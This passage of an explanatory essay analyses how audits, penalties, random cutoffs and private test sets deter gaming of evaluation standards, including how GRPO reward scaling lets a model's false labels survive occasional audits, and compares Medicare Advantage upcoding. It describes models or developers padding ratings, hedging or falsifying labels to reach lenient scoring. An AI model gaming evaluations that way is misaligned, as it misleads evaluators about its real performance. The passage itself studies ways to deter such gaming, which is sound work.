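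Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive the same condition for a firm that scores people on several features and can audit each feature at a different rate. In their running example, acceptance is worth 1 and an applicant who is caught loses 2 in total. Faking an asset report takes 0.2 of effort, and earning a genuine credential takes 0.6. At a 5% detection rate, the effort and expected loss from faking add up to 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% they add up to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20%. If earning the credential took more effort than acceptance was worth, a high audit rate would make the applicant give up instead of improving.

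The auditor has to deter every form of gaming that would benefit the developer. If a developer can reach a lenient tier by either padding or hedging its answers, auditing only for padding will lead to more hedging. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation of inspections is NP-hard when agents have overlapping options like these and the auditor has a hard cap on inspections. Replacing the cap with a price per inspection makes the problem tractable, at least when the only aim is deterrence.

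Rankings are harder to audit than pass marks. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) reports that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a threshold succeeds and much harder to find when only the top k do. A leaderboard resembles the second case because the value of a few extra points depends on how close the other entrants are.

Audits make mistakes, so more auditing isn't always better. Suppose an audit wrongly flags 2% of the honest answers it examines. Auditing 10% of answers with a penalty of 2 points deters gaming that would gain 0.2 points, and so does auditing 50% with a penalty of 0.4. Both lower the average honest score by 0.004 points, but the rarer audits take 2 points from one honest answer in 500, while the more frequent ones take 0.4 points from one in 100. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the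 harm of false accusations prefers rare audits with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone's welfare prefers frequent audits with mild penalties. They also find that welfare peaks at the audit level that just deters gaming.

### What a penalty means for a model or a developer

For a model in training, a penalty is a lower reward. Audits often take little extra work at this stage. AdaCtrl's training program, for example, already checks every difficulty tag, so q is 100% and the penalty only has to match the gain from gaming.

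Occasional audits can fail to deter false labels if the training method rescales rewards. Suppose GRPO samples 8 equally good answers, 4 of which carry a false label that adds 0.2 to their reward, and the trainer audits 10% of answers. In 66% of such groups, the audit misses all four false labels. GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards, which gives each false label a credit of +1 and each honest one −1, however small the gain was. In the other groups, the credit of a caught answer can't fall below −2.65, however large the penalty. Averaged over all groups, training therefore favours the false label at any penalty. To deter false labels, the trainer would have to audit about a quarter of the answers, even with an enormous penalty. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, restores the ordinary audit condition.

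A benchmark penalty has no effect on a finished model, so it has to fall on the developer who submits it. The evaluator could void the score, publish the finding or refuse later submissions. Voiding is a strong deterrent because a developer caught falsifying even one label loses the whole score. Suppose a submission has 100 answers that honestly average 0.6 points, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being audited. Falsifying one label gains 0.2 points but carries a 1% chance of losing the 60 honest points, an expected loss of 0.6. Falsifying all 100 labels gains 20 points but carries a 63% chance of losing all 80. A single mistaken finding would also void an honest submission, so developers should be able to contest findings.

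### Random cutoffs and private tests

Uncertainty about the rule can deter gaming without any penalty. In the tier example, a model gains 0.2 from the lenient standard and loses 2 for each unit of padding in its rating. Suppose the evaluator draws the cutoff at random between 0.5 and 0.7 after receiving the answers. Raising a rating by 0.01 then improves the chance of the lenient standard by 5 percentage points, which gives an expected gain of 0.01 and a loss of 0.02, so no model gains by padding.

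A drawback of the random cutoff is that chance now decides some cases. An answer rated 0.65 qualified for the lenient standard under the old cutoff but now misses it a quarter of the time. A random cutoff also doesn't prevent gaming when a model can freely choose its label, because the model can always pick one that is certain to qualify.

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study secrecy about the tasks themselves. Their question is which tasks a developer will train for, so the developer responds to the choice of test instead of choosing a standard. The game goes as follows:

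1. The evaluator announces how it will pick tasks and score them.
2. The developer builds the model that it expects to score best.
3. The evaluator picks the tasks and publishes the score.

The evaluator wants good average performance over all the tasks that matter to society, but knows only some of them. Truong and colleagues prove that in this case no published, fixed set of tasks is guaranteed to produce the best model for society. They take a model that doesn't have the top published score and add an unknown task on which it does so well that it has the best average over all tasks. This worst-case result shows that such a task could exist, not that every public benchmark produces a model far from the best.

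The proposed remedy is to draw one task at random from a private set. The developer then does best by training for every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely each one seems. These can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. The resulting model falls short of the best possible one by at most 4B × TV. Here B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task, and TV is the distance between the developer's beliefs about how likely each task is and the tasks' real importance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

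The incentive to cover unknown tasks depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator. A developer who correctly guesses that the private set covers only mathematics will still train only for mathematics. The bound is also loose. If scores run from 0 to 1 and B is 1, it rules nothing out once TV reaches 0.25.

A score from a single task is very noisy. Averaging k tasks divides the variance by about k, but the developer also learns from each task in the published results what the evaluator tends to ask. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs and there are N possible tasks, the limit on the shortfall after t rounds is proportional to kt/(kt + N). With 400 possible tasks and ten rounds, that fraction is 2% if the evaluator uses one task per round and 44% if it uses 32. To offset what the developer learns, the evaluator can keep adding tasks in neglected areas, for example by following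 up users' reports of failures.

Truong and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in many subjects. They fitted eight underlying skills to the results of 48 AI systems, then built a pool of 400 tasks from the questions. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that used four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight.

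When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks the evaluator released. With a random private task, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result. Over 200 rounds, leaks steadily increased the shortfall if the evaluator never corrected its coverage, but with corrections the shortfall rose and then fell. Revealing many tasks and correcting slowly was the worst combination, which Truong and colleagues say describes many current benchmarks. The experiment checks the theory against a realistic pattern of skills, but it involved no real developer or trained model.

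### When secrecy hurts

Research on strategic classification gives less support for hiding rules. Suppose the evaluator expects padding and raises the tier cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7, counting on deserving answers to move up too. If the new cutoff is secret and a developer guesses 0.65, it will raise its deserving answers only to 0.65, and they will miss the tier. *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity", and gives conditions under which this is positive, so that publishing the rule is better.

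The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about effort. In the game of Truong and colleagues, training for a task always makes the model better at it, so uncertainty spreads useful work over more tasks. When a cutoff is hidden, the effort may be useless padding, and a wrong guess about the cutoff wastes that effort or puts a good answer in the wrong tier. Hiding the choice of tasks therefore seems more promising than hiding the rule that assigns answers to tiers.

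Private tests also require outsiders to trust the evaluator. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a compromise in which developers freeze their submissions before the organisers unseal the problems, and every model runs in the same setup. Afterwards the organisers release the tasks and code so anyone can check the results. The same procedure could keep a cutoff or a set of rubrics sealed until the answers are submitted. The drawback is that every event needs new material.

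### Diagnosis codes in US Medicare

Health insurance is a well-measured case of people gaming a standard that depends on their own reports. Members of Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people over 65, can stay in the traditional version, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the plan a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score based on the diagnoses the insurer reports. More diagnoses bring a higher payment, and the insurer keeps more money if the member's care costs less than the payment. The insurer's reports therefore help set the budget against which its spending is measured.

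Traditional Medicare provides a comparison much like the payoff test, because diagnoses don't affect most of its payments. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimate that the same people have risk scores 6 to 16% higher in a private plan than they would in traditional Medicare. They based this on how average scores among all seniors rose as private plans gained market share. If healthier or sicker people had only moved from one kind of insurance to the other, the average over both would have stayed the same.

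The government already corrects for this by reducing every private plan's scores. As of 2014, excess payments were about $2 billion a year with the reduction and would have been about $10.5 billion without it, according to UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015), a university report on an earlier version of the study.

The latest official estimate is larger. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that private plans' risk scores will be about 10% higher in 2026 than for similar people in traditional Medicare. After the standard 5.9% reduction, the gap is about 4%, worth $22 billion. The gap before the reduction was about 14% in 2024, and MedPAC attributes most of the decline to a new risk formula that is less sensitive to coding.

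This figure is disputed. A memo from an insurers' advocacy group (Buck, 2026, *MedPAC*) cites an analysis by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme. The analysis puts the difference in coding at only 1.5 to 2%.

Even if MedPAC is right, the gap doesn't measure fraud. Private plans may record real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare have no reason to write down, and MedPAC says the available data often can't separate the causes. But insurers can also search for extra diagnoses. Healthcare Dive describes chart reviews, in which a plan goes through members' records to find and add diagnosis codes. MedPAC attributed about $24 billion of overpayments to these reviews in 2023.

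A uniform reduction has the same fault as a raised cutoff when costs differ. In 2024, 16% of private plans' members were in plans that lost more from the reduction than they had gained from extra coding. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional level and kept most of the advantage. Geruso suggested giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. Many of those diagnoses do predict costs, however, and audits could in principle make it possible to keep them in the formula.

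The audits have been slow and have covered little. CMS checks whether medical records support the diagnoses of a sample of members. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, a trade association's summary, gives a federal estimate of about $17 billion a year in overpayments from unsupported diagnoses. In early 2026, CMS expected to recover money soon only from its audits of 2011 to 2013.

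A 2023 rule would have let CMS extrapolate from the sample to all of a plan's members under the same contract. Healthcare Dive reported that a federal judge struck it down in 2025 because CMS hadn't given the industry proper notice. Mondaq's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* says that CMS has appealed and hasn't decided whether to extrapolate from its audits of 2020 payments, which sample 35 to 200 members per contract.

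The audit condition shows why extrapolation matters. Suppose a contract has 50,000 members, each with a false diagnosis worth $1,000, so the insurer gains $50 million. If CMS samples 200 members and recovers only their overpayments, the insurer repays $200,000, or 0.4% of the gain. If CMS extrapolates from the sample to the whole contract, the insurer repays the full $50 million. But that only cancels the gain, so without a fine or fraud prosecution as well, false codes are still profitable on average if the insurer has any chance of escaping the audit.

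Enforcement may become stronger. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, September 2026) reported that audits by the health department's inspector general found almost $180 million in overpayments at two plans over two years. In November, CMS proposed changes to its own audits that it expects to bring in about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026). The changes aren't final, but if that figure is comparable with the $17 billion estimate of overpayments from unsupported diagnoses, they would recover about half of those overpayments.

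Insurers are much more like developers than like models. They have money at stake, employ people to find codes, and can adjust to a rule over several years. Their behaviour suggests that an organisation will exploit a profitable choice of standard on a large scale if audits are weak, but it isn't evidence that a language model would do so while answering.

An evaluator can give the same model the same questions under different payoffs as many times as necessary, whereas Medicare can't insure the same person in both systems at once. But Medicare can check a diagnosis against a medical record, and the evaluator has no such document for a label such as "unsure".
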